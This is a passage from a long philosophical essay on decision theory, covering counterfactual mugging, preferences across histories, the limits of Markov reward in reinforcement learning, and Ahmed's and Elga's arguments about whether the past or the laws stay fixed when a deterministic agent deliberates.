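It pays only if b is at least 100, and at exactly 100 it is indifferent. Let b be 150.

This agent values paying too highly. Suppose the coin has landed heads but Omega hasn't found the agent yet, so the agent can still hide, and the prize in the tails world depends only on whether the agent would pay if asked, not on whether it would hide. The agent values hiding at 100 and meeting Omega at 150, so it seeks Omega out and would give up as much as $50 to meet it. A UDT agent would hide, because it would then have $100 in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,100, compared with $5,050 if it let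 Omega find it.

Replacing the bonus with a penalty of 150 for refusing avoids this. Paying is then worth 0, refusing is worth −50, and never meeting Omega is worth 100. The agent pays when Omega asks and hides when it can, like the UDT agent. But 150 is still arbitrary. If Omega asked for $200, with the same $10,000 prize in the other world, this agent would refuse and a UDT agent would pay. If Omega asked for $100 and the prize was only $50, this agent would pay and a UDT agent would refuse.

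The right size for the bonus follows from the conditions under which a UDT agent pays. Let h be the prior probability of heads, c the sum that Omega asks for, and Z the prize. If Omega predicts perfectly and the agent values each dollar equally, paying is better under the prior when (1 − h)Z is greater than hc, which means when c is less than Z(1 − h)/h. The agent that updates pays when c is less than b. For the two agents to agree at every price, it must be the case that

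b = Z · (1 − h)/h.

If Omega is fallible, the right-hand side also needs a factor of p − r, the amount by which being willing to pay raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. The table gives the bonus for several versions of the problem, with Omega asking for $100 in each.

| Prior probability of heads | Prize | p − r | Bonus needed to match UDT | Does a UDT agent pay $100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
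| 0.5 | $10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 0.5 | $50 | 1 | 50 | No |
| 0.99 | $10,000 | 1 | about 101 | Yes, barely |
| 0.999 | $10,000 | 1 | about 10 | No |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | No |

This preference for paying is odd because its strength depends on the prior odds of a coin toss whose result the agent already knows, and on the size of a prize in a world that the agent thinks never came about. Suppose the agent learns before the toss that the coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000 rather than half the time, and that Omega takes this into account. The bonus for paying then has to fall from 10,000 to about 10. The agent has only changed its belief about a coin, but the encoding represents this as losing nearly all its desire to pay.

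People have some preferences a little like this. Someone who loses a bet usually thinks she should pay, and may feel more strongly about it if the terms were generous to her. She cares about honoring a fair bargain, and how fair it was depends on the odds at the time. A preference for keeping to good bargains might explain why a person would pay Omega in the original problem. But hardly anyone's feelings about a lost bet would match the odds multiplied by the winnings in every case, and an agent whose feelings did match would in effect be doing the updateless calculation.

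The calculation can be built into the agent's values because expected utility multiplies probabilities by values. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and a ticket that might win it a banana. It might think the ticket has a 50% chance of winning and like bananas twice as much as apples, but its indifference fits equally well with thinking the chance is 20% and liking bananas five times as much.

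In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. He thought this mattered because people regard beliefs, much more than values, as things that can be right or wrong. He mentioned Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an idealized humanity would want, partly by correcting people's false beliefs, while treating their values with more respect. Faced with someone who pays Omega, such an AI would have to decide whether the weight she gives to the tails world is a mistake to correct or a value to respect.

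Dai leaned toward counting such weights as values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considered the idea that all possible worlds are real and that an agent's probabilities represent how much it cares about each. His reason was that the probabilities an agent has before observing anything seem bound to be arbitrary, and arbitrariness is more tolerable in values than in beliefs. One reader objected that he might then as well care only about worlds where everything goes his way. The reply was that he presumably doesn't care only about those worlds, and that he doesn't adopt such a prior for the same reason he doesn't give everything infinite utility. This reply assumes that how much an agent cares about each world is a fact the agent can't change to suit itself. If so, saying that an agent cares about the tails world after seeing heads is a factual claim about the agent, and it could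 be false.

### Fair coins and branching worlds

The bonus made paying attractive within a single history. Another approach is to let the agent's preferences about one history depend on what happens in others, which makes them non-separable. Most versions of expected utility theory rule this out with an assumption called independence. In Dai's explanation, A and B are things that could happen in one possible world, and C and D are things that could happen in another. If an agent prefers A and C together to B and C together, it must also prefer A and D to B and D.

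The economist Peter Diamond described a well-known apparent exception in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one kidney to give and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. The doctor doesn't mind which of them gets it but would rather toss a fair coin than give it to Ann outright. If both outcomes have a value of 1, tossing the coin is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1, the same as giving the kidney to Ann, so the values of the outcomes can't explain the preference. When Ann wins the toss, the doctor seems to value the fact that Bob could have won.

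The philosopher John Broome replied that the outcomes need fuller descriptions. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her", and a doctor who cares about fairness can value the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Tossing the coin is then better, and independence still holds. Anyone who ranks whole histories can easily give this reply, because a history in which a doctor tosses a coin already differs from one in which she doesn't.

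Without some limit, though, the same move would excuse any violation of independence. Broome therefore held that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. So people who disagree about a case like Diamond's have to argue about which preferences are reasonable, which they can't determine from the preferences' mathematical form.

Dai's own example is harder to redescribe. An agent will eat a piece of fruit, and then the universe will end. One transparent box contains an apple and another contains an orange. The contents of two opaque boxes depend on a coin flip, with one containing an apple on heads and an orange on tails, and the other the reverse. Suppose the agent prefers either opaque box to either transparent one. It then prefers an apple on heads if tails brings an orange, but an orange on heads if tails brings an apple, which violates independence.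 Dai doubted that this would make the agent a "money pump", which others could drain through a series of trades, because he thought a money pump required circular preferences.

Nobody treats anyone unfairly in this example. When the agent eats its apple on heads, it values the fact that it would have eaten an orange on tails, so the redescribed outcome must be "an apple, where tails would have brought an orange". An agent that pays Omega out of preference needs a similar outcome, "$100 poorer, where tails would have brought $10,000". The doctor's case is different because the draw actually takes place and Bob has a claim to the kidney. Broome's reply therefore supports a preference for paying less than it may seem to.

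The case for such preferences would be stronger if the other histories existed. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Some defenders of the interpretation argue that a rational agent should weight the branches as other people weight possibilities, and maximize the weighted sum. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that rationality doesn't require this. An agent in a branching universe could have preferences about the whole universe, much as a parent has preferences about a whole family. His example is a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust.

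Price also imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, and he thinks it rational to accept if the risks are small. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. He is much less happy about this, and it doesn't help to hear that the copy will wake up in a different branch with a very low weight. Ordinarily, he can disregard the version of himself for whom the operation goes badly because that person will probably never exist, but in a branching universe that person will exist, however low the weight of his branch.

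Price thinks his argument has no counterpart if there is only one actual history, since there are then no other branches to care about. He considers someone who believes in objective probabilities and cares about them directly, but he counts the comparison against that kind of belief. If he is right, preferences across histories suit an updateless agent that believes the tails world is real. For such an agent, paying Omega is like giving up $100 so that someone else can have $10,000. An agent that thinks the tails world never existed cannot cite any such beneficiary.

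Believing in the other branches doesn't guarantee that the agent will pay, either. Price suggests that a reasonable agent might set a baseline and try not to let anyone in any branch fall below it for the sake of modest gains elsewhere. An agent that would let no branch fall to $0, whatever the gain elsewhere, would refuse to pay Omega.

### What rewards and rankings cannot express

In reinforcement learning, a designer typically gives an agent a reward at every step, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can express any task with such a function. The paper considers three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, or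 as an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, it proves that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks in certain environments.

In one example there are two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Two policies do this. Any reward function that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state. But then the agent does equally well by taking the same action in both states, which the task forbids. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting they found some that no reward function could express, so the failures are not limited to contrived examples.

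A ranking of whole histories handles these tasks easily. The designer can assign 1 to every history in which the agent keeps going in the direction it first took, and 0 to all others. The difficulty comes from scoring one step at a time, and later work has identified what this assumes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues add a condition to the standard axioms of expected utility and show that a Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, suffices exactly when the condition holds. They prove that this condition is equivalent to a "memoryless" axiom, under which an agent's preference between two ways of continuing never depends on what has already happened. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result and show that an ordinary sum of rewards requires an even stronger condition.

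People who care about the past often violate the memoryless axiom. For example, survivors might want to finish a flood wall only because volunteers died building it, so which future they prefer depends on what has already happened. A designer could still give an agent this preference with a Markov reward, but only by including the deaths in the description of the present state.

Rankings of whole histories have limits of their own. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, one of which is a function that gives every trajectory a number, as v does for histories. Suppose an agent wants a certain trajectory to occur with a probability of at least 50%, and doesn't care how much higher the probability is. If there is only one alternative trajectory and p is the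 probability of the one the agent wants, then the expected value is

p · v(wanted) + (1 − p) · v(alternative).

As p increases, this rises at a constant rate or not at all. If it rises, 90% is better than 50%, and if it doesn't, 50% is no better than 10%, so no v gives the agent the preference described. Similarly, Skalse and Abate found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. In a single round, this is true of any function on histories that ignores how the player settled on a move, because the mixture's value is the average of the three moves' values, and at least one move must be as good as the average.

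The claim that a ranking of histories can represent any pattern of choice therefore holds for any definite list of acts, but not for every preference about how likely the agent is to do something. In Diamond's example, Broome could include the fair toss in the history because it was an event. A preference about probabilities alone may involve no such event.

Subramani and colleagues connect these limits to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which underlies much of expected utility theory. Preferences among lotteries over a finite number of trajectories fit some value function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, one of which is a form of independence. The preference for "at least 50%" must therefore violate one or more of them. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the preference is unreasonable or the axioms are too strict.

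They also prove that no function on trajectories can distinguish two policies that differ only in situations the agent never reaches. This result doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, even though the agent in the tails world is never asked for $100. In their models the environment responds only to what the agent does, whereas Omega responds to what the agent *would* do. The two policies therefore produce different tails histories, because the agent receives $10,000 only if its policy is to pay.

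Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, generalize from such results by comparing a reward function to an expression in a language, whose meaning is the preferences it represents. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions that order everything the same way mean the same thing. They report that newer methods can express goals such as keeping a total within a certain range, and they expect that much remains to be found. Their comparison suggests that an agent with the right bonus and an agent with updateless weights could be the same agent in two notations, but only if the two descriptions matched in every case. A fixed bonus matches UDT in few cases.

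### When a ranking explains a choice

If the only evidence is that an agent once paid Omega $100, the claim that it was maximizing some v adds nothing to the fact that it paid. The claim becomes informative when someone restricts v before seeing the choices. For example, an observer might assume that the agent cares only about its final balance, that it updates on what it sees, and that the same v applies to every problem. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent will refuse, so if it pays, at least one of them is false.

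Further tests can help to find out which. Omega can change the price, the prize and the odds, and the observer can check whether the agent hides from Omega or comes looking for it. If the agent pays any sum below $150 whatever the odds and the prize, a fixed taste for paying is a good explanation, and the agent isn't choosing timelessly in any interesting sense. But if it stops paying when the price reaches Z(1 − h)/h across different versions of the problem, an observer who assumes that it cares only about money and chooses by its prior probabilities can predict each new choice from the terms of the problem. An observer who believes in a bonus can match these predictions only by using the same formula to calculate a new bonus each time.

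An observer may still be unable to tell from behavior whether an agent does the updateless calculation itself or its builder did it beforehand for every case and stored the results as bonuses. If the agent is a program, someone can read the code to find out. The stored bonuses would also fail as soon as Omega offered terms the builder hadn't thought of.

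## What stays fixed in deliberation, the past or the laws of nature?

The causal rule is to hold fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. If the laws of nature are deterministic, she cannot fully follow this rule when she compares her options. She can influence neither the distant past nor the laws, but together they imply everything that happens later, including what she does. To suppose that she acts differently, she has to let one of them vary. If she lets the past vary, she is comparing histories that differ at every moment, which is how Ahmed thinks everyone should picture a choice.

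### Why something has to change

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) illustrates the conflict with someone who reads a sentence without blinking. It is natural to think that if she had blinked, the distant past and the laws would have been the same, and whatever follows from them would also have been true. But under determinism, the past and the laws imply that she didn't blink. So if she had blinked, she wouldn't have blinked, which is absurd. One of the assumptions must be false, and the one about what follows is the hardest to give up.

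Lewis gave up the assumption about the laws. On his account, if she had blinked, history would have been exactly the same until a few seconds before the blink. Then a "small miracle", probably inside her head, would have made her blink. The miracle is a minor exception to the actual laws.

Dorr gives up the assumption about the past. On his account, if we had acted differently, the laws would still have held without exception, and the past would have been microscopically different all the way back. Lewis doubted that there are such worlds, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, later states depend continuously on earlier ones, so a world that starts in a slightly different state can stay as close to ours as we like over any finite period.

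Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't care about a tiny miracle or a few displaced atoms. The disagreement between Lewis and Dorr matters to an agent whose value function depends on the exact state of the past or on which laws are true. Ahmed designed two bets that give an agent a stake in the past or the laws.

### Betting on the past

In Kment's version of the first bet, an agent who is certain of determinism decides whether to raise her arm. Let Q be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, implies that she keeps her arm down. Each act counts as accepting a bet on Q.

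| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keeps her arm down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She is certain that Q is true if she keeps her arm down and false if she raises it. So she can't win or lose $10. She will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she keeps it down. Kment compares raising the arm to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

But under CDT she should raise it. Q is about yesterday and the laws, so her choice doesn't influence whether it is true. If q is her credence in Q, then

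U(raising) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(keeping it down) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10.

Raising her arm comes out ahead by 9 whatever q is, even though she knows it will cost her a dollar. It comes out ahead because the calculation gives weight to a history in which she raises her arm although yesterday's state and the actual laws rule that out. On Lewis's account that history is possible, because a small miracle would have let her raise it. An evidentialist gives such histories no weight and keeps her arm down.

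The causal calculation has the same form as the argument for two-boxing, since raising her arm is better by $9 whether Q is true or false. Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that the case is just Newcomb's problem again. He replaces the bets with preferences. An agent strongly wants the world to have been, 10,000 years ago, in a state that, given the laws, implies she will lower her hand now. She also enjoys raising her hand. The ancient state is in effect a prediction that she will lower it. That state would be good news, but she can't do anything about it. She can only decide whether to have the small pleasure of raising her hand, and Schwarz is inclined to think she should.

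Schwarz also thinks the wording of the bet makes keeping the arm down look better than it is. Ahmed first describes the proposition as the claim that the past *causes* her to lower her hand. This may mean little more than that she will lower it, and not by chance. In that case she controls whether the proposition is true, and even under CDT she should lower her hand.

Kment's version uses another wording, which mentions the laws of "the actual world". Schwarz compares this to a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. The bet pays $1 if the proposition is true and costs $10 if it is false, while a bet against it pays $10 if the proposition is false and costs $1 if it is true. The first bet looks like a sure win. But suppose the agent takes it and asks what would have happened if she had taken the other. Her bet, at least, would have been different from how it actually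 is, so it seems she would have won $10. She has confused the trivial proposition that the world is however it is with the proposition that the world is exactly like this one in every detail. Kment avoids the ambiguity by stipulating that "the actual world" refers to this particular world, but a reader's intuition may still respond to the other meaning.

How the bet is settled also matters. If the bookmaker only checks whether her hand went up, the payoff depends on her hand rather than on the past, so she should lower it.

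A fair test therefore has to specify a past state of the world directly, as McNamara's version does in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. The proposition is written on a slip of paper and concerns only the intrinsic state of the world at some distant time. The agent is almost certain of the laws that connect this state with her choice. McNamara still finds it absurd for her to take the bet she will almost certainly lose. Careful wording doesn't remove the disagreement, but it makes the case resemble Newcomb's problem with a nearly infallible oracle, where many causalists already take both boxes.

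### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's second bet is harder for causalists to accept. An agent is highly confident that a deterministic theory D is true, and she has to affirm or deny it. She cares only about saying something true. It seems obvious that she should affirm D, and Schwarz agrees, although he has doubts about the other case.

With Lewis's counterfactuals, however, CDT favors denying D. Suppose that her credence in D is 0.95, that she thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny it, and that if D is false, it would have been false whatever she did. If D is true and she is going to affirm it, then had she denied it, a small miracle would have made D false and her denial true. If D is true and she is going to deny it, then had she affirmed it, D would have been false, and so would her affirmation.

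| Situation | Credence | Would affirming D be true? | Would denying D be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will affirm it | 0.475 | Yes | Yes |
| D is true and she will deny it | 0.475 | No | No |
| D is false | 0.05 | No | Yes |

If a truth is worth 1 and a falsehood 0, affirming D is worth 0.475 and denying it is worth 0.525. If she becomes more or less confident that she will affirm D, both values change by the same amount, so denying it is still worth 0.05 more.

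Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines a colleague asking such an agent why she rejected a theory she has so much evidence for. She would have to answer that she does believe it. But because she was going to deny it, she would say, it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no choice but to say something false. Schwarz observes that this answer would hardly satisfy the colleague.

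### Elga's proof

Ahmed argued against existing causal theories one at a time, so a causalist could hope that some new theory would handle both bets. Elga proved that no theory can handle both if it values an act by averaging v over histories using a supposition function.

The proof uses two decisions. In each, the agent either raises her hand (A₁) or doesn't (A₂). As before, D is a deterministic theory, and her credence in it is above ½. In the first decision, raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. She wants only to say something true, and her value function is v₁.

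The second decision, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", is a variant of the bet on the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She would greatly like H to be true, which is worth M to her, and she slightly prefers not to raise her hand, which is worth T. M and T correspond to the million and the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. Her value function in this decision is v₂.

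The table gives the values of the different kinds of history, followed by the probabilities on the supposition of each act.

| | H and D both true | H true, D false | H false, D true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ if she raises her hand | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| v₁ if she doesn't | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v₂ if she raises her hand | M | M | – | 0 |
| v₂ if she doesn't | – | M + T | T | T |
| Probability, supposing A₁ | a | b | 0 | c |
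| Probability, supposing A₂ | 0 | d | e | f |

The dashes mark combinations that get probability zero because no possible history contains them. If H and D are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she doesn't. The other probabilities can't be negative, and each row adds up to 1.

In the first decision, affirming D has value a and denying it has value d + f. If she should affirm D, then

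a > d + f.

In the second decision, raising her hand has value Ma + Mb. Keeping it down has value (M + T)d + Te + Tf, which equals Md + T because d, e and f add up to 1. If she should keep it down, then Ma + Mb < Md + T, or

a + b − d < T/M.

A causalist thinks this verdict is correct for any positive M and T, just as two-boxing is correct however large the million and however small the thousand. The probabilities on the left don't depend on M or T, so a + b − d has to be smaller than every positive number. It therefore can't be positive, which means that

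a ≤ d − b.

Combining the two results gives d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f < 0. This is a contradiction, because neither b nor f can be negative.

The proof shows that at least one of the following claims is false:

- **Bet:** Decisions of the first kind are possible, and in all of them the agent should affirm D.
- **Two-box:** Decisions of the second kind are possible, and in all of them she should keep her hand down.
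- **Suppositional:** Some theory that evaluates acts with a supposition function gives the right verdict in both kinds of decision.

Elga also shows that the trouble arises because anyone confident of deterministic laws can't hold fixed both those laws and the state of the world in 1900. Suppose that H and D each have the same probability whichever act she supposes. Then a + b = d, and a and e both equal P(D). Since d + e + f = 1, it follows that 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most ½. But a equals her credence in D, which is above ½, so H and D can't both keep their probabilities.

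Evidentialists can easily avoid this problem because they already reject Two-box, but they face an awkward case too. Schwarz imagines an agent with strong evidence for a theory L and for a claim about the state of the early universe, which together imply that she will lower her arm. Lowering it signals that she accepts both, and raising it signals that she rejects their conjunction. If she raises it, the conjunction must be false, so her signal is certain to be true. If she lowers it, her signal is only very likely to be true. So EDT, like every other theory that uses a supposition function, favors raising it and rejecting what her evidence supports. This seems less serious than the laws bet, because she would very probably be telling the truth either way.

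### Letting the past depend on the act

Dorr keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. An agent who uses his counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's formula affirms D and keeps her arm down in the bet on the past. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because only microscopic features of the past vary with her act, and the oracle's prediction isn't one of them.

Dorr's main argument is about Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank's career would have been devoted to a mistake. That seems plainly false. Frank could also avoid regretting anything foolish he did by telling himself that his life's work would otherwise have been mistaken. His decisions would be equally strange. If he cares about his work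 more than anything else at stake, his best option would be whatever he most expects to do. For example, if he has always bought ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, he should keep buying them.

On Dorr's view, if the agent had acted differently, the past would have been different, but her act would not have caused the difference. Dorr thus gives up the principle that an agent should hold fixed everything she can't causally influence. Ahmed objects that such a theory is no longer causal. Dorr replies that two-boxers naturally justify their choice by saying that they would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can rely on that counterfactual without a theory of causation to support it.

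Schwarz would prefer Dorr's theory to EDT, but he doubts that it gives the agent a good reason to lower her hand in his version of the past case. If she lowered it, the ancient state she hopes for would have obtained, but not *because* she lowered it. Nothing good would result from lowering her hand, and she dislikes doing it.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021) raise a more damaging objection in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. A scientist who believes in determinism has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state, and she has to affirm or deny this in a paper. If she is going to affirm it and it is true, then on Dorr's account, the past would have been different if she had denied it, and her denial would have been true. So she would never do worse by denying it, exactly as in the laws bet. Dorr can reply that people try to discover the laws but rarely try to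 discover the exact state of the universe at a time. This is a reasonable defense of his account of ordinary speech, but a weaker defense of a decision theory, since causalists rely on Newcomb's problem, which is also far-fetched.

### Excluding what the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose excluding some outcomes before calculating expected value. In their example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. A bet on it wins her a $10,000 car if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she also knows that if it is true, the laws of nature imply that she won't bet. By the causal calculation, betting is worth 0.99 · 10,000 − 0.01 · 10, or $9,899.90, but if she bets, she is certain to lose $10.

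Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone would win the car if she bet and the proposition were true. They think this is irrelevant, because she could win it only if the laws were different. For each act, they drop the dependency hypotheses on which the agent knows that the act would break the laws. They then rescale the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses to sum to 1 and apply Lewis's formula. Betting is now worth −$10 to Simone, and in Ahmed's past bet, raising the arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the laws don't rule out a mistaken prediction, so no hypotheses are dropped and the agent takes both boxes.

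On this reply, dominance reasoning does not apply when the agent knows that the laws exclude some of the outcomes, but how sure she has to be is left open. If she must be certain, a slight doubt about determinism makes the losing bet rational again. Any lower threshold seems arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 99% confidence would be enough but 98.99% would not.

Kment gives a counterexample to Sandgren and Williamson's rule. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads. The agent is certain of determinism but doesn't know how the coin landed. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if either Q is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if Q is true and the coin landed tails. Each act could lawfully lead to a win or a loss, so the rule excludes nothing. As in CDT, raising her arm is then worth more (0.6q + 0.4) than keeping it down (0.6q).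 But she knows that if she raises her arm, Q is false and she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, Q is true and she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a 60% chance.

Kment's own theory starts from the principle that she should hold fixed every fact her decision doesn't affect, including both the past and the laws. To evaluate an act, she assumes that it is compatible with all of them. This amounts to using EDT on the assumption that those facts determine whether she does the act, using CDT on the assumption that they don't, and taking a weighted average:

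U(A) = w · (evidential value of A, if those facts determine the choice) + (1 − w) · (causal value of A, if they don't).

The weight w is her credence that those facts determine whether she does A, given that A is compatible with them.

Kment's theory handles both of Ahmed's bets in their usual forms, but it gives up unrestricted dominance and the claim that two-boxing is always right. It also makes even slight doubts about free choice important. Suppose that the contestant in Newcomb's problem initially thinks a full box as likely as an empty one, and one-boxing as likely as two-boxing, whether or not the past and the laws determine her choice. One-boxing is then worth 990,000w + 500,000(1 − w), and two-boxing is worth 11,000w + 501,000(1 − w). One-boxing is better if w is above about 0.001, which requires only about 0.2% credence that the past and the laws determine her choice. Few people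 could rule out determinism that firmly, so in this version of the problem, the theory implies that nearly everyone should one-box.

The values of the two acts also jump suddenly. If the agent is certain that the past makes one of her acts 99.99% likely without determining it, one-boxing has a value of 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she becomes certain that the past does determine her act, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment accepts this jump because the agent's credence that the box is full, on the assumption that one-boxing is compatible with the past and the laws, also jumps from 0.5 to 0.99.

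The theory also doesn't always support affirming the more probable laws. In another of Kment's examples, the agent gives 60% credence to L being true and determining that she denies it, 10% to L being true and determining that she affirms it, and 30% to L being false and the laws not determining her choice. To evaluate affirming L, she sets aside the 60%, which leaves a probability of 0.1/0.4, or ¼, that L is true. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the 10%, which leaves a probability of 0.3/0.9, or ⅓, that L is false. She should therefore deny L, even though she is 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it conflicts with Elga's Bet.

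### Denying that there is a decision

Joyce responded to Ahmed's past bet in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. As Sandgren and Williamson report, Joyce argued that if each state in the agent's description of the problem already implies what she does, she is only trying to find out what she will do, not deciding. The case is then not a genuine Newcomb problem, and the causalist's dominance argument doesn't apply to it. Joyce can still count ordinary choices as decisions under determinism. Someone choosing whether to take an umbrella can describe the states as "rain" and "no rain", which don't imply either act. In Ahmed's bet, the agent can't leave out what determines her act, because the payoffs depend on it.

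The drawback is that decision theory then gives no guidance in cases where some choices still seem better than others. Sandgren and Williamson ask why an agent should not face a decision just because she cares about a fact that determines her act. Kment describes a case in which someone almost certain that determinism is true can bet for or against it.

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
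|---|---|---|
| Bets on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | wins nothing |
| Bets against it | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

If she faces a real decision only when determinism is false, it seems she should consider only the right-hand column and bet against determinism to gain a dollar. Kment presents this as a consequence of Joyce's reasoning, not as Joyce's own claim, but it is a strong objection to evaluating acts that way.

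### Revising the counterfactuals

Several replies keep the causal approach but change the account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Williamson and Sandgren suggest including impossible worlds, which are descriptions that contain a contradiction. The world in which the agent denies D could then have the same past and laws as ours, although together they imply that she affirms it. Her denial would be false in that world, so her confidence in D again favors affirming it. The contradiction must be confined to her act, since otherwise anything could be true in that world. Schwarz, who had suggested something similar, worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. The value function v would have to rank impossible courses of events, which gives up Elga's Suppositional.

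Williamson and Sandgren alternatively read the bet as being about whether *this* world obeys D. The agent then wins by affirming D if and only if D is true here, whatever the laws would have been elsewhere. To anyone who insists on the other reading, they reply that it doesn't describe a coherent decision. Both proposals solve the problem with the laws bet but bring back the problem with the past bet, so Williamson and Sandgren combine them with their earlier rule about excluded outcomes. Kment objects that two such different repairs don't explain what the bets have in common.

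In 2022 Gallow also proposed a new semantics for counterfactuals, which McNamara compares to theories based on causal models. This approach gives up the standard account, on which a counterfactual is about the most similar possible world.

McNamara keeps the standard account but argues that what counts as similar depends on the context. For example, someone declines to bet on heads, and a fair, genuinely random coin then lands heads. It seems true that she would have won if she had accepted the bet, so we hold the result fixed even though it came after her decision. But it doesn't seem true that she would have won if the bookmaker had tossed a different coin. McNamara's explanation is that the choice of coin causally influenced the toss, but her decision did not. The context also makes certain questions salient, and we hold the answers to those questions fixed when we evaluate counterfactuals.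 Frank and Nancy are debating whether the law is true, so the law stays fixed when someone imagines a glass of water on the lectern.

This approach gives up the idea that one supposition function works for every decision. Elga had suggested that such an approach was worth exploring, but noted that it needs a rule for which facts stay fixed in which decision, especially when a case combines a bet on the past with a bet on the laws. Without an independent rule, someone could choose whichever context gives the answer she wants.

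Schwarz himself is tempted by the more modest view that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either case, because supposing an act may be undefined when the propositions at issue are about the past and the laws in this way. This view avoids the absurd advice but gives up the seemingly obvious advice to affirm D.

### Changing the credences

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco questions a different step in Elga's proof, the assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both decisions. Learning what the prizes are can change what an agent expects to do, and therefore what she thinks someone predicted.

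In Fusco's example, an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the agent would go. The agent is initially 75% confident that the predictor expected her to stay. Staying is therefore worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so the agent inclines toward staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and there is another $5 for the agent in Secaucus. Going is then better by $5 whatever was predicted. As the agent inclines toward going, she becomes less confident that the $20 is in her account. She starts with the same credences in both problems but ends with different ones.

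Elga's inequalities contradict each other only if a to f stand for the same numbers in both decisions. The letters may stand for different numbers if the agent's credences have changed by the time she acts. If she instead faces both decisions at once, her payoffs from the two are added together, and keeping her hand down is no longer sure to be better. If saying something true is worth more to her than T, the combined problem is not a Newcomb problem.

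Fusco's reply blocks the proof as Elga stated it, but changing the agent's credences isn't enough to defend the usual forms of CDT. In the laws bet, any theory that holds the state of 1900 fixed requires a + b = d. So a can't be greater than d + f, and affirming D can't be better than denying it, whatever the agent's credences are. A causalist who wants both verdicts must also hold different things fixed in the two decisions, or give positive probability to combinations that no possible history contains.

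### Whether the agent chooses between different pasts

The laws bet is better evidence than the past bet, because even Schwarz, who leans toward raising his hand in the past case, thinks an agent should affirm the laws she believes in. If she does so by holding them fixed, and considers only possible histories, then under determinism the histories she compares have different pasts. A causalist can accept this, as Dorr does.

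The further claim that she has reason to act for the sake of a better past depends on cases in which she cares about the difference, and judgments about those cases conflict. Ahmed, Kment and McNamara would keep the arm down in the past bet, while Schwarz leans toward raising it. The case of the scientist with evidence about an exact past state also shows that letting the past vary can give advice as bad as letting the laws vary does. The bets therefore support comparing histories with different pasts, but they don't show that an agent can choose her past the way she chooses whether to raise her arm.

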